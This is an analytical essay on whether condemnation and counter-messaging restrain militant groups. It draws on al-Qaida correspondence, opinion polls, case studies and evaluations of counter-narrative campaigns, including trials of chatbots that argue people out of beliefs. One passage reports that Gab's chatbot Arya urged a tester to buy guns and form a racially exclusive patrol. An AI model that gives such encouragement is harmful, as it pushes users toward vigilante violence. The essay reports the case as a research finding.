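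Atiyah ordered Zarqawi to consult bin Laden and Zawahiri before any major decision, such as declaring war on the Shia or expanding the fighting into neighbouring countries. He forbade Zarqawi to kill any respected Sunni cleric or tribal leader in Iraq, whatever the man had done. He also told him to send messengers to Waziristan, a task he considered more important than operations like "the hotels in Amman". Atiyah even hinted that Zarqawi might step aside if Zarqawi found someone more suitable.

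Atiyah's reasons were similar to Zawahiri's. He explained that al-Qaida was in a "stage of weakness" and should overlook people's faults until it had full power, when it could behave differently. He told Zarqawi to smile at people even while cursing them in his heart. Atiyah also wrote warmly of justice and mercy as Islamic duties, and we can't tell how much of that he meant, but he never told Zarqawi that the deaths of the wedding guests were in themselves a reason to stop.

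The Combating Terrorism Center's commentary on the letter, *Letter Exposes New Leader in Al-Qa`ida High Command* (2006), points out that al-Qaida's communications were poor. Atiyah suggested that Zarqawi use internet forums to get in touch. Leaders in that position may fear losing support but be unable to do much about it.

### Bin Laden's letters

In May 2011 American commandos killed bin Laden at his house in Abbottabad, Pakistan, and took his computer files. A year later the US government released 17 of the documents. Lahoud, Caudill and colleagues (2012), in *Letters from Abbottabad*, compare studying so small a selection to judging a jacket from one sleeve. The researchers did not choose the documents, and a government that wanted to embarrass al-Qaida had an obvious reason to pick letters in which bin Laden complained about his allies. The CIA released hundreds of thousands more files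 in 2017.

In public, bin Laden spoke about what the West and Arab rulers did to Muslims, but in these letters he was preoccupied with the harm done to them by other jihadists. In 2010 he told Atiyah, by then one of his closest aides, that he planned to announce "a new phase to correct [the mistakes] we made" and to win back people who no longer trusted jihadists. He thought al-Qaida's regional allies routinely used the old legal doctrine about human shields, meant for rare emergencies, to excuse killing bystanders.

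The remedy he proposed was a written code. He asked Atiyah to draft a memorandum under which each regional commander would:

- consult al-Qaida's central leadership before acting,
- keep tight control of attacks that might kill bystanders,
- apologise and explain if bystanders died anyway, and
- leave statements to the media to a central office.

If a commander refused to apologise, the central leadership would do it for him. Bin Laden wanted the commanders to commit themselves formally.

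Bin Laden was trying to redirect the violence more than to reduce it. He wanted the regional groups to stop attacking at home and concentrate on the United States, which he called "our desired goal". The Combating Terrorism Center notes that the same letter discusses operations abroad at length. Bin Laden told Atiyah to have the North African branch provide up to 200,000 euros to a man who would organise attacks in Western countries. He also described a plan to shoot down aircraft carrying President Barack Obama or General David Petraeus. Muslim disapproval had made him more careful with Muslim lives and, if anything, keener to kill Americans.

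Bin Laden had little power over the groups he wrote about. Lahoud and colleagues conclude that the groups either did not consult him or would not follow his directions.

| Group | What al-Qaida's leaders wanted | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Its Iraqi branch, by then called Islamic State of Iraq | Reconciliation with other Sunni fighters; fewer attacks that repelled Muslims | It kept bombing civilians, and al-Qaida expelled it in 2014 |
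| Pakistani Taliban | An end to indiscriminate attacks on Muslims | Its attacks on civilians continued |
| Its branch in Yemen | No Islamic state yet; attacks on the United States instead of Yemeni forces | It seized towns in southern Yemen in 2011 |
| Al-Shabaab, in Somalia | Milder punishments and more attention to economic development | It kept its harsh rule, and Zawahiri admitted it to al-Qaida in 2012 |

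Atiyah and another senior figure wrote to the leader of the Pakistani Taliban, threatening to act publicly unless he reformed. Adam Gadahn, an American who worked on al-Qaida's media, wanted al-Qaida to go further and disown its Iraqi branch. He had been preparing an appeal to Arab Christians when the branch attacked a Catholic church in Baghdad in 2010, and he abandoned the appeal because nobody would have believed him. As of 2012, no senior leader had taken his advice to disown the branch.

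Al-Qaida kept some of bin Laden's code after his death. In 2013 Zawahiri published guidelines that told fighters to avoid killing non-combatants and to stay away from mosques and markets. That December gunmen from the Yemeni branch killed patients and doctors at a military hospital in Sanaa, and video of the killings disgusted Yemenis. The branch's military commander apologised, said that one of the men had disobeyed orders, and offered compensation to the families. This was roughly the procedure bin Laden had wanted. The commander's response is also the nearest thing in al-Qaida's record to a commander changing his behaviour because of public disapproval, although it came after the deaths.

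A group that manages to hold back may become stronger. Bin Laden wanted restraint because he expected it to bring in recruits, money and places to hide. A government that frightened al-Qaida into sparing Muslim civilians would save lives but might then face a more popular enemy.

### Opinion in other countries

Opinion changed in other countries too, though the change in Jordan was unusually sudden. The following figures come from Pew surveys that asked Muslims whether violence against civilians in defence of Islam was often or sometimes justified. The most recent column is from Pew Research Center's *Concerns about Islamic Extremism on the Rise in Middle East*, a survey of April and May 2014.

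| | 2002 | 2005 | 2006 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 43% | 57% | 29% | 15% |
| Lebanon | 74% | – | – | 29% |
| Pakistan | 33% | 25% | 14% | 3% |
| Indonesia | 27% | 15% | 10% | 9% |
| Turkey | 13% | 14% | 17% | 18% |
| Nigeria | – | – | 46% | 19% |

Confidence in bin Laden also fell. Among Indonesian Muslims it dropped from 59% in 2003 to 26% in 2011, and among Palestinian Muslims from 72% to 34% over the same period. In Pakistan it dropped from 52% in 2005 to 18% in 2010.

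Pew's analysts link several of these declines to attacks close to home, such as the 2005 assassination of the former Lebanese prime minister Rafiq Hariri. The pattern does not hold everywhere. In Nigeria, support for suicide bombing rose from 8% in 2013 to 19% in 2014, while such bombings became more common. In Pakistan, support peaked at 41% in 2004 and had fallen far before the wave of suicide attacks in 2007. In Bangladesh, which had seen few suicide bombings, 47% of Muslims supported them in 2014, so perhaps many were thinking of Palestinians or Iraqis when they answered.

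On these figures, jihadist violence had lost much of its public support by the spring of 2014. A few weeks after Pew finished its interviews, Islamic State captured Mosul, Iraq's second-largest city, and 2014 was one of the deadliest years for terrorism on record. Public opinion may well have hurt particular leaders, but it plainly did not limit the violence as a whole.

### Chemical, biological and nuclear weapons

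Terrorists have rarely used these weapons, which could reflect moral restraint, but Wilner's two examples are weak evidence of it. Tactical judgment could explain the cancelled cyanide attack on New York, and fear of Israel could explain the Hamas official's objection to poison.

A ruling from 2003 is a better test. In May of that year the Saudi cleric Nasir al-Fahd published an opinion that Muslims could use weapons of mass destruction against the United States, arguing mainly that Americans had killed Muslims on a comparable scale. If a religious prohibition had been the main thing holding al-Qaida back, his opinion should have made such an attack more likely, at least among people who respected him, but none came. The Saudi authorities arrested al-Fahd that month and broadcast his retraction in November. He later disowned the retraction, and his original text stayed in circulation. Zawahiri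 drew on it in 2008, in the same book in which he defended himself against Dr Fadl.

Al-Qaida's leaders seem to have had little reluctance to seek weapons of mass destruction. Bin Laden said in 1998 that acquiring them was a religious duty, and before 2001 his organisation tried to obtain biological and nuclear weapons. It failed mostly because it lacked expertise and material and, after 2001, a safe place to work. Its Iraqi branch also showed little reluctance. It added chlorine to truck bombs in 2006 and 2007, and later, as Islamic State, it used chemical weapons in Iraq and Syria after capturing territory and industrial facilities.

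Some militants do seem to have had scruples, since al-Fahd probably would not have written the opinion otherwise. Individual scientists or recruits may also have refused to take part for reasons that left no trace. But for the leaders, lack of capability explains nearly everything that moral restraint would explain, and it also explains the cases where a group went ahead. Tactical judgment explains some of what remains, since ordinary bombs are cheaper and more reliable.

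### Islamic State

Islamic State is the hardest case for the theory because its leaders publicized the kind of brutality that Zawahiri had urged Zarqawi to avoid. They filmed beheadings with several cameras and distributed the videos worldwide. In early 2015 they released a video of fighters burning a captured Jordanian pilot alive.

They also ignored a serious attempt at delegitimization. In September 2014 more than a hundred Muslim scholars signed an open letter to the group's leader, Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, and his followers. The scholars argued point by point, with citations, that Islam forbids killing journalists and aid workers, torturing prisoners, enslaving people and declaring a caliphate without the consent of Muslims generally. This was criticism of conduct, the kind that ought to work best. The next month the group's English-language magazine published an article defending its enslavement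 of Yazidi women.

Recruits kept arriving. The Soufan Group, a security consultancy, estimated that about 12,000 foreigners had gone to fight in Syria by June 2014, and that between 27,000 and 31,000 had gone to Syria and Iraq by the end of 2015. These figures include people who joined other armed groups, but Islamic State attracted a large share. Its numbers fell only after it began losing territory and Turkey tightened its border.

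Disgust did so little partly because a group that can draw members from all the world's Muslims doesn't need most of them to tolerate it. Thirty thousand people is about one in every 50,000 Muslims, and a film that repels nearly everyone may still attract the few the group wants. The cruelty also helped in battle, because soldiers who had seen the films were more inclined to run.

Islamic State's money came largely from oil, taxes and extortion in the territory it ruled. The people there could not withdraw their support without risking their lives, so in the model of a leader's choice, Baghdadi had very little popular support to lose. Zarqawi had depended on Sunni tribes who could change sides, and in 2006 and 2007 many did, with American pay and weapons. Islamic State's leaders learned from that experience, and murdered hundreds of members of a tribe that rebelled against them in eastern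 Syria in 2014 and hundreds more from another tribe in western Iraq.

The scholars may have dissuaded people who would otherwise have gone, though nobody has a good estimate of how many. But the episode shows that a militant group will not necessarily moderate itself after respected clerics condemn its conduct in detail.

### Omagh and Ermua

Two nationalist groups in Europe faced a backlash from people they claimed to represent. They are useful comparisons because religion played little part in the arguments against them.

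The Real IRA was a small faction that rejected the Northern Ireland peace agreement of April 1998. On 15 August it set off a car bomb in the market town of Omagh, killing 29 people, one of whom was pregnant with twins. The bombers had telephoned misleading warnings, which led the police to unwittingly move people towards the car. The dead included both Catholics and Protestants. Even Sinn Féin, the party associated with the older Provisional IRA, condemned the attack without qualification.

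Within days the Real IRA apologised and suspended its attacks, and in early September it declared a ceasefire. Such a quick response fits the theory well, but the group faced other pressures besides the outrage. The Irish parliament rushed through tougher laws, and members of the Provisional IRA reportedly visited dissidents at home and told them to stop. Because the organisation was small, those visits alone would probably have been enough to persuade it.

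The restraint was also temporary. In 2000 the Real IRA bombed a London bridge and fired a rocket at the headquarters of Britain's foreign intelligence service, and in 2009 it shot dead two soldiers outside their barracks. It never again killed civilians on the scale of Omagh. That may be because its members feared another outcry, but they were also under heavy surveillance and several of their bombs failed.

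ETA, which fought for an independent Basque state, provides a cleaner test because the public objected before the killing. On 10 July 1997 it kidnapped Miguel Ángel Blanco, a 29-year-old councillor from the Basque town of Ermua, and gave the Spanish government 48 hours to move ETA prisoners to jails in the Basque Country. Huge crowds across Spain, including many Basques, demanded his release, so ETA's leaders had an unusually clear warning of how people would react if he was killed. ETA still shot him, and he died the next day.

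Millions more people marched after Blanco's death. ETA murdered several more councillors from his party over the next year before declaring a ceasefire in September 1998. Blanco's murder had isolated ETA's political allies, which helps explain the ceasefire. ETA also had something to gain, because the main Basque nationalist parties had just agreed to work with those allies, and the peace agreement in Northern Ireland had shown that a ceasefire could bring political gains.

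Election results suggest that Basque voters rewarded the ceasefire. The party closest to ETA won about 18% in the Basque regional election of October 1998. ETA resumed its attacks at the end of 1999 and killed 23 people in 2000, and the party's share fell to about 10% in the 2001 election. This is the conditional disapproval that the theory requires, since the party gained support when ETA held back and lost it when ETA killed. ETA's leaders still chose to resume killing, and they gave up violence for good only in 2011, after years of arrests, a court ban on the party, and growing pressure from their own political allies, who had concluded that the attacks were ruining their prospects.

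### Who produced the backlash?

In Amman, Omagh and Ermua, the militants did most of the damage to their own reputations. Jordanians objected to the attack on a wedding party without any government persuading them to. If researchers count these cases as successes for delegitimization, they wrongly credit policymakers with that damage. To justify a policy, researchers would have to show that a government's effort caused a backlash or made one stronger.

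Governments did contribute. Jordanian television broadcast the confession of a fourth Amman bomber, whose explosive belt had failed. Spanish political parties called for marches. The Americans published Zawahiri's letter, presumably hoping to embarrass both men, and the hotel bombings followed within a month. In each case the publicity coincided with public anger, and the polls cannot separate their effects. The University of Jordan did not begin interviewing until three weeks after the bombings.

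The letters help a little. Bin Laden complained in 2010 that "the mistakes of the jihadis were exploited by the enemy", which had further separated them from the public. He apparently thought hostile publicity had made matters worse, but he put the mistakes first, as Atiyah had done when he wrote about Algeria. Both men were trying to control unruly commanders, so they had a motive to stress the commanders' faults and say less about what their enemies had done well.

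Comparing atrocities that received different amounts of news coverage could give a better answer. Some happen on quiet days and dominate the news, while others coincide with an earthquake or an election and get far less attention. If opinion of the militants fell much further after the well-covered atrocities, publicity would be adding to the damage, and a government might be able to provide it. If opinion fell equally after both, people would be hearing enough about the killings without the government's help.

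## Do government counter-narrative campaigns work?

Militants do much of the damage to their own reputations, but for about twenty years governments have also tried to discredit them. Some government campaigns spread counter-narratives, and others spread alternative narratives, which offer a non-violent story without addressing the extremist one. These campaigns are a government's most direct way to delegitimize militants. Few governments have tested them well, although testing should be fairly easy because the government decides who sees the message and when.

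### Three government campaigns

The American, Saudi and British governments made very different choices about the audience, message, messenger and channel for their campaigns, and about how to measure the results.

In December 2013 the US State Department launched "Think Again Turn Away", an English-language campaign against jihadist recruitment. Its staff argued with militants and their admirers on Twitter in the department's name. The campaign's best-known video, from 2014, combined Islamic State's own footage of executions and bombed mosques with sarcastic captions, including "Run, do not walk to ISIS Land". It got more than 800,000 views on YouTube, but some viewers had presumably read about it in the news. Rita Katz, who runs a company that monitors jihadists online, complained that the department was giving militants a larger audience by arguing with them.

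Saudi Arabia's Sakinah ("tranquillity") campaign began in 2003. Volunteers who knew Islamic law debated individual users in extremist forums and chat rooms about the texts that militants cite. The campaign was officially independent, but the Ministry of Islamic Affairs supported it. In January 2008 the ministry announced that Sakinah had persuaded 877 people to give up their radical ideas.

That number is much more relevant than a count of views. But the ministry did not explain how the volunteers decided that someone had changed his mind, and nobody tracked a comparable group who had not talked to the volunteers. Some users may also have agreed with the volunteers because the country imprisons extremists and they suspected that the police were reading.

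Britain's Home Office set up its Research, Information and Communications Unit in 2007. One of its projects, Help for Syria, advised people on how to raise money for Syrian refugees. The government feared at the time that some Britons who wanted to help would travel to Syria and join armed groups. In 2016 the *Guardian* revealed that the campaign had delivered leaflets to 760,000 homes and spoken to thousands of students at university fairs without disclosing that the government was behind it. The Home Office has published no controlled evaluation of whether the leaflets kept anyone from travelling.

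| | Think Again Turn Away | Sakinah | Help for Syria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audience | English speakers whom jihadists might recruit | Users of extremist forums | Britons who wanted to help Syrians |
| Message | Islamic State murders Muslims and lies | Militants misread Islamic law | There are peaceful ways to help |
| Messenger | The State Department, openly | Religious volunteers with ministry support | A campaign that hid its government backing |
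| Channel | Twitter, YouTube and other social media | One-to-one online debate | Leaflets, university fairs and the internet |
| Reported result | Views and followers | 877 people persuaded | Homes and students reached |

The American and British figures show that people received a message, and the Saudi figure is a claim that some believed it. None of the three governments showed that its campaign had dissuaded anyone from joining or funding a militant group.

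### What became of the American offices

In 2016 the State Department replaced the office behind "Think Again Turn Away" with the Global Engagement Center, which relied more on foreign partners to deliver its messages. Congress soon gave the center a second task, countering disinformation from states such as Russia and China, which became most of its work. Republicans accused it of helping to censor Americans. Congress let its legal authority lapse, and it closed in December 2024. The department moved some of the work to a smaller office, which Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed in April 2025.

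The argument over these offices was about free speech and had little to do with whether counter-narratives restrain terrorists. But the American and British governments have also cut funding for the wider field of preventing violent extremism, according to *Preventing and Countering Violent Extremism?* (Sommers and Nasrallah, 2026), an assessment for the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism in The Hague.

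### Nineteen experiments, mostly on students

*Counter-narratives for the prevention of violent radicalisation* (Carthy, Doody and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 19 studies, 12 of them randomised trials. In the 11 trials it pooled, people who received a counter-narrative scored 0.38 standard deviations lower (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.52) on risk factors for radicalisation, such as hostility towards another group. At that effect size, the average person who received the message would score lower than about 65% of the people who did not. Seven weaker studies, which compared the same people before and after a message and had no control group, found almost no change.

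The participants' average age was 24, and most were university or secondary-school students. Most of the studies took place in North America. Very few participants can have been close to joining a violent group, and most of the "extremist narratives" in the studies were ordinary prejudices. In one study, Romanians read favourable descriptions of Hungarians. So the pooled result is mainly evidence that a sympathetic message can make students somewhat less prejudiced for a short time.

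Carthy and colleagues also compared techniques. Negative numbers mean that the risk factors fell.

| Technique | Trials | Effect, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Showing members of the other group behaving well | 6 | −0.40 |
| Giving a different account of the same events | 3 | −0.39 |
| Inoculation: warning people about propaganda and rebutting it before they see it | 1 | −0.57 |
| Persuading people through a story | 1 | +0.08 |

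Each of those rows comes from a single trial, and the differences between techniques were not statistically significant. This is not enough evidence to conclude that governments should inoculate people and stop telling them stories.

Similar messages could also have opposite effects. Israeli school students who read about Poles who had rescued Jews during the Holocaust, and then heard from a Polish rescuer, felt that they had more in common with Poles. American students who watched film clips of helpful Muslim characters became more willing to live near Muslims but also scored much higher on a measure of stigma toward them. Carthy and colleagues suspect that the Israelis responded to meeting a real person, in which case the counter-narrative may not have caused the change.

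The review found no demonstrated effect on the intention to act violently, which is what governments care about most, but hardly anyone had measured it. The reviewers put three results under this heading. One was American students' support for US military action in Muslim countries, and the other two were agreement with statements from extremist propaganda. None of these measures a person's own intention to hurt anybody, so the review provides almost no evidence on whether counter-narratives reduce it.

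### Do counter-narratives backfire on the people most at risk?

In *Countering Extremist Speech Online*, Goldfien and Woolslayer (2016) warned the State Department that attempts to correct people's beliefs often fail and can backfire. They recommended combining online campaigns with work against recruiters in local communities.

Bélanger, Nisa and colleagues (2020), in *Do Counter-Narratives Reduce Support for ISIS?*, tested this with a real terrorist group. They recruited 886 American Muslims through an online survey company and randomly assigned each to read either a neutral paragraph about politics or one of nine short messages against Islamic State. The messages had three types of content:

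- a social message about the civilians the group had killed and the schools and hospitals it had destroyed,
- a political message that its leaders were selfish opportunists who lied to their followers, and
- a religious message that quoted a verse of the Quran against killing.

The researchers attributed each type to the US government, an imam or an Islamic State defector. Participants then rated their agreement with statements such as "I would consider joining this group" on a seven-point scale.

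On average, the nine messages slightly reduced support for Islamic State, but only two did so clearly on their own: the political message from a defector, which lowered support by about 0.8 points, and the social message from an imam, which lowered it by about 0.5. The religious message had no significant effect overall.

Bélanger and colleagues expected the messages to work badly on people with a high "need for closure", a desire for firm answers that earlier research had linked to extremism. For five of the nine messages, the link between need for closure and support for Islamic State was significantly more positive than in the control group. This happened with the religious message from all three speakers and the social message from the defector and the imam, but with none of the political messages. The researchers concluded that counter-narratives increase support for terrorism among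 the people most at risk, and advised governments against using such messages.

If they are right, a campaign could win over thousands of people who would never have joined and lose the few who might. But the evidence for a backfire is weaker than their conclusion suggests. They measured need for closure with two statements, about enjoying a structured life and disliking unpredictable situations, and most people who agree with these are not potential terrorists. They also compared all nine messages with the same control group of about 90 people, in which people with a higher need for closure supported Islamic State slightly less. If that difference was a fluke, it would have made all nine messages look worse for such people.

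Their follow-up tests were also inconclusive. Among people who had read the same message, those with a higher need for closure tended to support Islamic State more. A direct test would have compared people with a high need for closure who read the message with similar people who did not.

The sample was odd too. About half of the participants had a postgraduate degree, compared with 11% of American Muslims in a 2017 Pew survey. Their average score for supporting Islamic State was an implausibly high 3 out of 7. Some participants may have answered carelessly, or may not have been who they said they were. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that counter-narratives backfire, though they might, and campaigners should test for it.

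Bélanger, Snook and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging extremism*, later ran a randomised trial of a campaign with Sunni Muslims in the Middle East and North Africa. *A systematic integrative review of counter-messaging communication campaigns* (Treacy, Reed and Glazzard, 2024) describes its effects on attitudes to extremism as mixed, with some better and some worse. People who received the campaign agreed with its messages more than the control group did, but this agreement was not significantly linked to their views on extremism. One version of the campaign also made people more resistant to persuasion than the control group, while another made them less resistant. Bélanger and colleagues did not measure participants' views before the campaign.

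### Evaluations of live campaigns

Experiments usually make people look at a message, but a real campaign has to compete for their attention. Treacy and colleagues therefore looked for published evaluations of campaigns that organisations had actually run. They found 30, covering 25 campaigns, and rated one as high quality, eight as moderate and 21 as low. Most evaluators counted views, likes and shares, and read the comments. None designed an evaluation to measure behaviour, whereas the Lucknow experiment with clerics' messages at least recorded whether men kept wearing a wristband.

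Seven of the evaluations come from "Breaking the ISIS Brand", a project of the International Center for the Study of Violent Extremism (ICSVE), an American research organisation. ICSVE's *Breaking the ISIS Brand in Iraq using Counter Narrative Campaigns on Facebook* covers three campaigns from 2018. ICSVE advertised videos of former ISIS members, such as a 28-year-old Iraqi recruited with a promise to restore Sunni dominance.

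Advertisements for another of the project's campaigns reached nearly 1.3 million people, but viewers watched only 8% of the video on average. The campaign targeted Sunnis, but most of the comments came from Shias. For a different evaluation, the researchers questioned people before and after they watched a video. None of them had found terrorist groups appealing beforehand, and their answers did not change significantly, which the researchers counted as a success.

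The nearest thing to evidence about behaviour comes from ExitUSA, a project that helps people leave white supremacist groups. According to the British website Left Foot Forward, eight people contacted the organisation through Facebook after watching its videos. A self-described white nationalist, who had been active online for years, asked what he would personally gain by leaving. The campaign clearly reached some of its intended audience, and eight people leaving a violent movement would matter. But they may already have been looking for help, and nobody knows how many of them left.

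Larger programmes have not done better. The Jackson School of International Studies at the University of Washington reviewed four, including Peer 2 Peer, in which university students designed campaigns against extremism. It concluded that none could link its work to a measured fall in extremist behaviour. Peer 2 Peer could not clearly show that vulnerable young people had seen its content.

The one evaluation that Treacy and colleagues rated highly was a field experiment in Burkina Faso, in which villagers listened to a radio drama. Afterwards they were slightly less likely to think violence was justified, and 63% said they intended to work with the police, compared with 58% of people who had not heard it. Their attitudes to extremism did not change significantly. An evaluation of American-funded radio programmes similarly found that listeners took more interest in civic life but thought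 no worse of al-Qaida. Broadcasts may be better at encouraging people to cooperate with the authorities than at changing what they think of militants. Such cooperation could still restrain militants through denial, but it would not discredit their beliefs.

Reed, Glazzard and Treacy note in a later article, *Do CVE counter-messaging campaigns work?*, that 16 of the 25 campaigns did not report using any theory or guideline, and that only two had written down how their messages were supposed to achieve the intended result. Without that explanation, even a careful evaluator would have trouble deciding what to measure.

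### Have evaluations improved?

Evaluations have improved a little. Four of the 30 were randomised experiments, all from 2020 or later. But Bressan, Stoffel and Heidrich (2025) surveyed specialists each year from 2023 to 2025 for *Trends in Violent Extremism, Prevention and Evaluation* and found little progress overall. Most said that evaluators lacked money and that much of the work was unsystematic. They also thought that organisations had become worse at learning from the results. The 2025 survey is a rough guide because it had only 32 respondents in 11 countries, though they work on such evaluations. Governments commission and pay for most evaluations, which gives them some control over whether failures become public.

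Nearly half of the respondents thought their country was unprepared for future extremist threats. One threat they named was "nihilistic" violence by people, often very young, who belong to online groups that promote cruelty for its own sake. A counter-narrative would do little against it, because such people offer no political or religious justification to dispute.

Sommers and Nasrallah reviewed hundreds of documents on preventing extremism outside rich countries and concluded that counter-messaging rests on "shaky evidence". They also argue, more fundamentally, that discrediting militant groups' ideology does not address why the groups grow or how they keep control. In their account, these groups grow mainly because governments mismanage and abuse their citizens, and they keep control by coercing people and making money from smuggling, kidnapping and other crimes.

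None of these reviews deals specifically with governments. *Government-Led Communication Campaigns for Reducing Violent Extremism* (Hassan, Brouillette-Alarie and colleagues, 2025) is a plan for one that would. The review is for the Campbell Collaboration, an international network that publishes systematic reviews of social policy, and had apparently not appeared by early December 2026.

The review's plan covers only campaigns in which the government openly acknowledges its role, which would exclude Help for Syria. It also excludes one-to-one conversations, which were the core of Sakinah. These exclusions make the campaigns easier to compare, but they leave a large gap, because the review will not show whether secret campaigns or one-to-one conversations worked.

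### Why laboratory effects shrink in the field

In *The efficacy and effectiveness of counter-extremism interventions*, Roozenbeek, van der Linden and Lavie-Driver list several reasons why a message that works in a laboratory may fail outside it. People can refuse to take part. Even when they participate, the effect is often modest and limited to a small fraction of the relevant audience. Results from rich countries often fail to replicate in poorer ones. Researchers can also overestimate how long an effect lasts, because answering questions about a message helps study participants remember it, and people who scroll past an advertisement aren't asked any. A campaign can also have consequences that its designers never looked for.

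These losses multiply. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 people in a country would join an armed group this year. A campaign shows its video to 300 of them, and 60 watch enough to understand it. Six change their minds, and three of those six stay at home as a result. The campaign has reduced recruitment by 0.3%. If the video also annoyed three other people into joining, recruitment would not have fallen at all.

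Researchers know least about the last step, from a changed mind to changed behaviour, which may fail if someone has reasons for joining besides ideology.

### Can chatbots argue people out of extremist beliefs?

Unlike videos, Sakinah's volunteers could answer people's objections, but each volunteer could talk to only a few people. AI chatbots might be able to answer objections from millions, and several recent trials suggest that they can change fairly stubborn beliefs.

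Rabb, Levontin and colleagues recruited 1,224 American adults who believed an antisemitic conspiracy theory. They randomly assigned some to discuss it with Anthropic's chatbot Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they had instructed to debunk it. Those participants' belief fell substantially compared with that of the control groups. This trial is the closest to the problem governments face, because such theories are part of many extremist ideologies.

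*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) reports trials run in the days after the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 and the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The 1,514 participants were Americans who suspected a conspiracy. A conversation with a chatbot reduced their suspicions, compared with an irrelevant chat or a fact sheet. In some analyses, those who had the conversation were also less inclined to believe other conspiracy theories one to two months later. The comparison with the fact sheet matters because most campaigns provide something similar.

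*Interactions with large language models increase support for refugees* (Bashardoust, Bykanova and colleagues, 2026) tested several kinds of conversation in three experiments with 1,358 people. Role-play conversations raised support for refugees by 9.7 percentage points and support for related policies by 5.7 points. Hostility to refugees is common in far-right propaganda, but most people who oppose admitting refugees are not extremists.

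These effects look larger and more consistent than those of most counter-narratives. But none of the three trials set out to recruit supporters of a violent group, and all participants had agreed to take part. A committed militant might refuse to talk to the chatbot. The trials also measured beliefs but not behavior. Blasiak (2026), in *The Exploration of Dialogue-Based AI Interventions in P/CVE*, calls the use of chatbots to prevent extremism "largely empirically untested". Practitioners told Blasiak that a single badly judged message could permanently put someone off seeking help, as could discovering that they had been talking to a machine rather than a person.

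Extremists can use chatbots too, and some chatbots encourage extremism without anyone planning a campaign. *Radicalisation in closed loops* (2026), a report by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism, contains several examples. As Tech and Social Cohesion's *Inside the Chatbot Extremism Loop* recounts, a tester told Arya, a chatbot from the social network Gab, about fears of crime by migrants. After several exchanges, Arya recommended buying guns and forming "a patrol group of trusted White men". Governments that deployed chatbots against extremism would therefore be competing with chatbots that reinforce it, and people who already hold extreme views can choose which to use.

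### Is weak evidence a reason to stop?

Defenders of counter-narratives correctly reply that weak evidence of an effect is not evidence of no effect. Most evaluations were too small or too crude to detect a modest benefit. RUSI's *Assessing Communications-Based Activities to Prevent and Counter Violent Extremism*, a commentary from a British defence research institute, adds that small projects often can't afford rigorous evaluation. It also notes that organisations keep some evaluations confidential to protect sensitive information, so the published record may not represent their work fairly. Reed and colleagues still think such campaigns may have some merit as part of a wider programme. A cheap campaign could be worthwhile even if it stopped only three recruits in a thousand.

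Defenders can also point to campaigns against smoking, illegal drugs and drink-driving. Reviews cited by Hassan and colleagues found that these campaigns brought some improvements in behaviour along with some unintended harm. But counter-narratives are meant for a much smaller group. A campaign can miss most smokers or drivers and still reach many of them, while potential terrorists are so rare that almost no one who sees a counter-narrative needs it.

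The defenders' reply supports testing campaigns more than expanding them. Governments have had about twenty years to run good trials, and campaigns could still backfire. A reasonable guess from the existing evidence is that counter-narratives slightly improve the attitudes of people who are not at risk. Their effect on people at risk is unknown.

Directly testing whether a campaign stops people from joining a violent group would be very hard. If one young man in 10,000 joined each year and a campaign cut that by a fifth, researchers would need about 3.5 million men in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Studying more common behaviour among people who have already shown an interest in extremism would be more practical. Search engines and video sites can already show advertisements to users who look for extremist material. They could randomly assign these users to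 see either a counter-narrative or an unrelated video, and record over several months who watched more extremist videos, gave money to an extremist cause or contacted an organisation that helps people leave.

Suppose 2% of the users who saw the unrelated video went on to give money, and the counter-narrative reduced this by a fifth. A trial would need about 17,000 people in each group if they all watched, but nearly two million in each if only one in ten did. Researchers could largely avoid this problem by giving both videos the same title and opening image, and comparing only the people who pressed play.

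To find out whether the campaigns backfire, those running the trial should identify the users most at risk by their earlier behavior, such as repeated visits to recruitment channels, and report their results separately. They would also have to commit in advance to publishing the results. The companies that run these sites hold nearly all the necessary data, so no government could carry out such a trial without their cooperation.

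## What separates the successes from the failures?

Condemnation seems to have made some militants more careful and had no visible effect on others. Five conditions could explain much of the difference:

1. The condemned act is clearly defined.
2. The actor needs a justification, for himself or for other people.
3. The actor depends on an audience that shares the standard his critics invoke.
4. That audience trusts the messenger.
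5. The condemnation eases if the act stops.

Nobody appears to have scored many groups on all five, so we don't know how often condemnation works when they all hold. But researchers have counted how many terrorist groups ended in each way, and those counts put a rough limit on what delegitimization could have achieved.

### How do terrorist groups end?

The RAND figures that Ashour cites come from Jones and Libicki's *How Terrorist Groups End* (2008), which studied 648 groups active between 1968 and 2006. Of these, 244 were still active in 2006, 136 had splintered, and 268 had ended, according to ASIS International's *The End of Terror* (2013). Jones and Libicki picked one main reason for each ending.

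| Main reason the group ended | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| It turned to non-violent politics | 43% | 115 |
| Police or intelligence agencies arrested or killed key members | 40% | 107 |
| It achieved its aims | 10% | 27 |
| Military force defeated it | 7% | 19 |

No category is specifically for groups that lost their legitimacy, but such groups could be in several of them. Leaders who lose their supporters may turn to politics, and disillusioned neighbours may talk to the police. Jones and Libicki also write in the full RAND report that groups without enough support may break up as members leave for stronger rivals. They left splintered groups out of the percentages because their members kept using terrorism.

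If lost legitimacy were the decisive cause of a fifth of the political endings and a tenth of the police ones (these fractions are invented), it would have ended about 34 groups, or 13% of those that ended and 5% of all 648. In most of those cases, the group's own violence would probably have damaged its legitimacy, so deliberate campaigns would account for a smaller share of the endings.

Audrey Kurth Cronin's *How Terrorism Ends* (2009) gives public opinion a larger role. Cronin studied 457 groups and identified six endings: the loss of a leader, negotiation, success, failure, repression, and a move into other kinds of violence or crime. Failure includes infighting and the loss of popular support. In *Roundtable on Audrey Kurth Cronin. How Terrorism Ends* (Alterman, Abrahms and colleagues, 2011), the political scientist Max Abrahms reports Cronin's view that a backlash against a group's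 violence is arguably "the most common" way groups come to give up terrorism.

These results are easier to reconcile than they look because the studies classify how terrorist groups end differently. If a public backlash leaves a group without supporters and the police then arrest its last members, Jones and Libicki would probably credit the police, while Cronin might classify the ending as the group's own failure. Cronin also found that negotiation rarely ends terrorism, but Jones and Libicki's large political category includes groups that stopped without any agreement.

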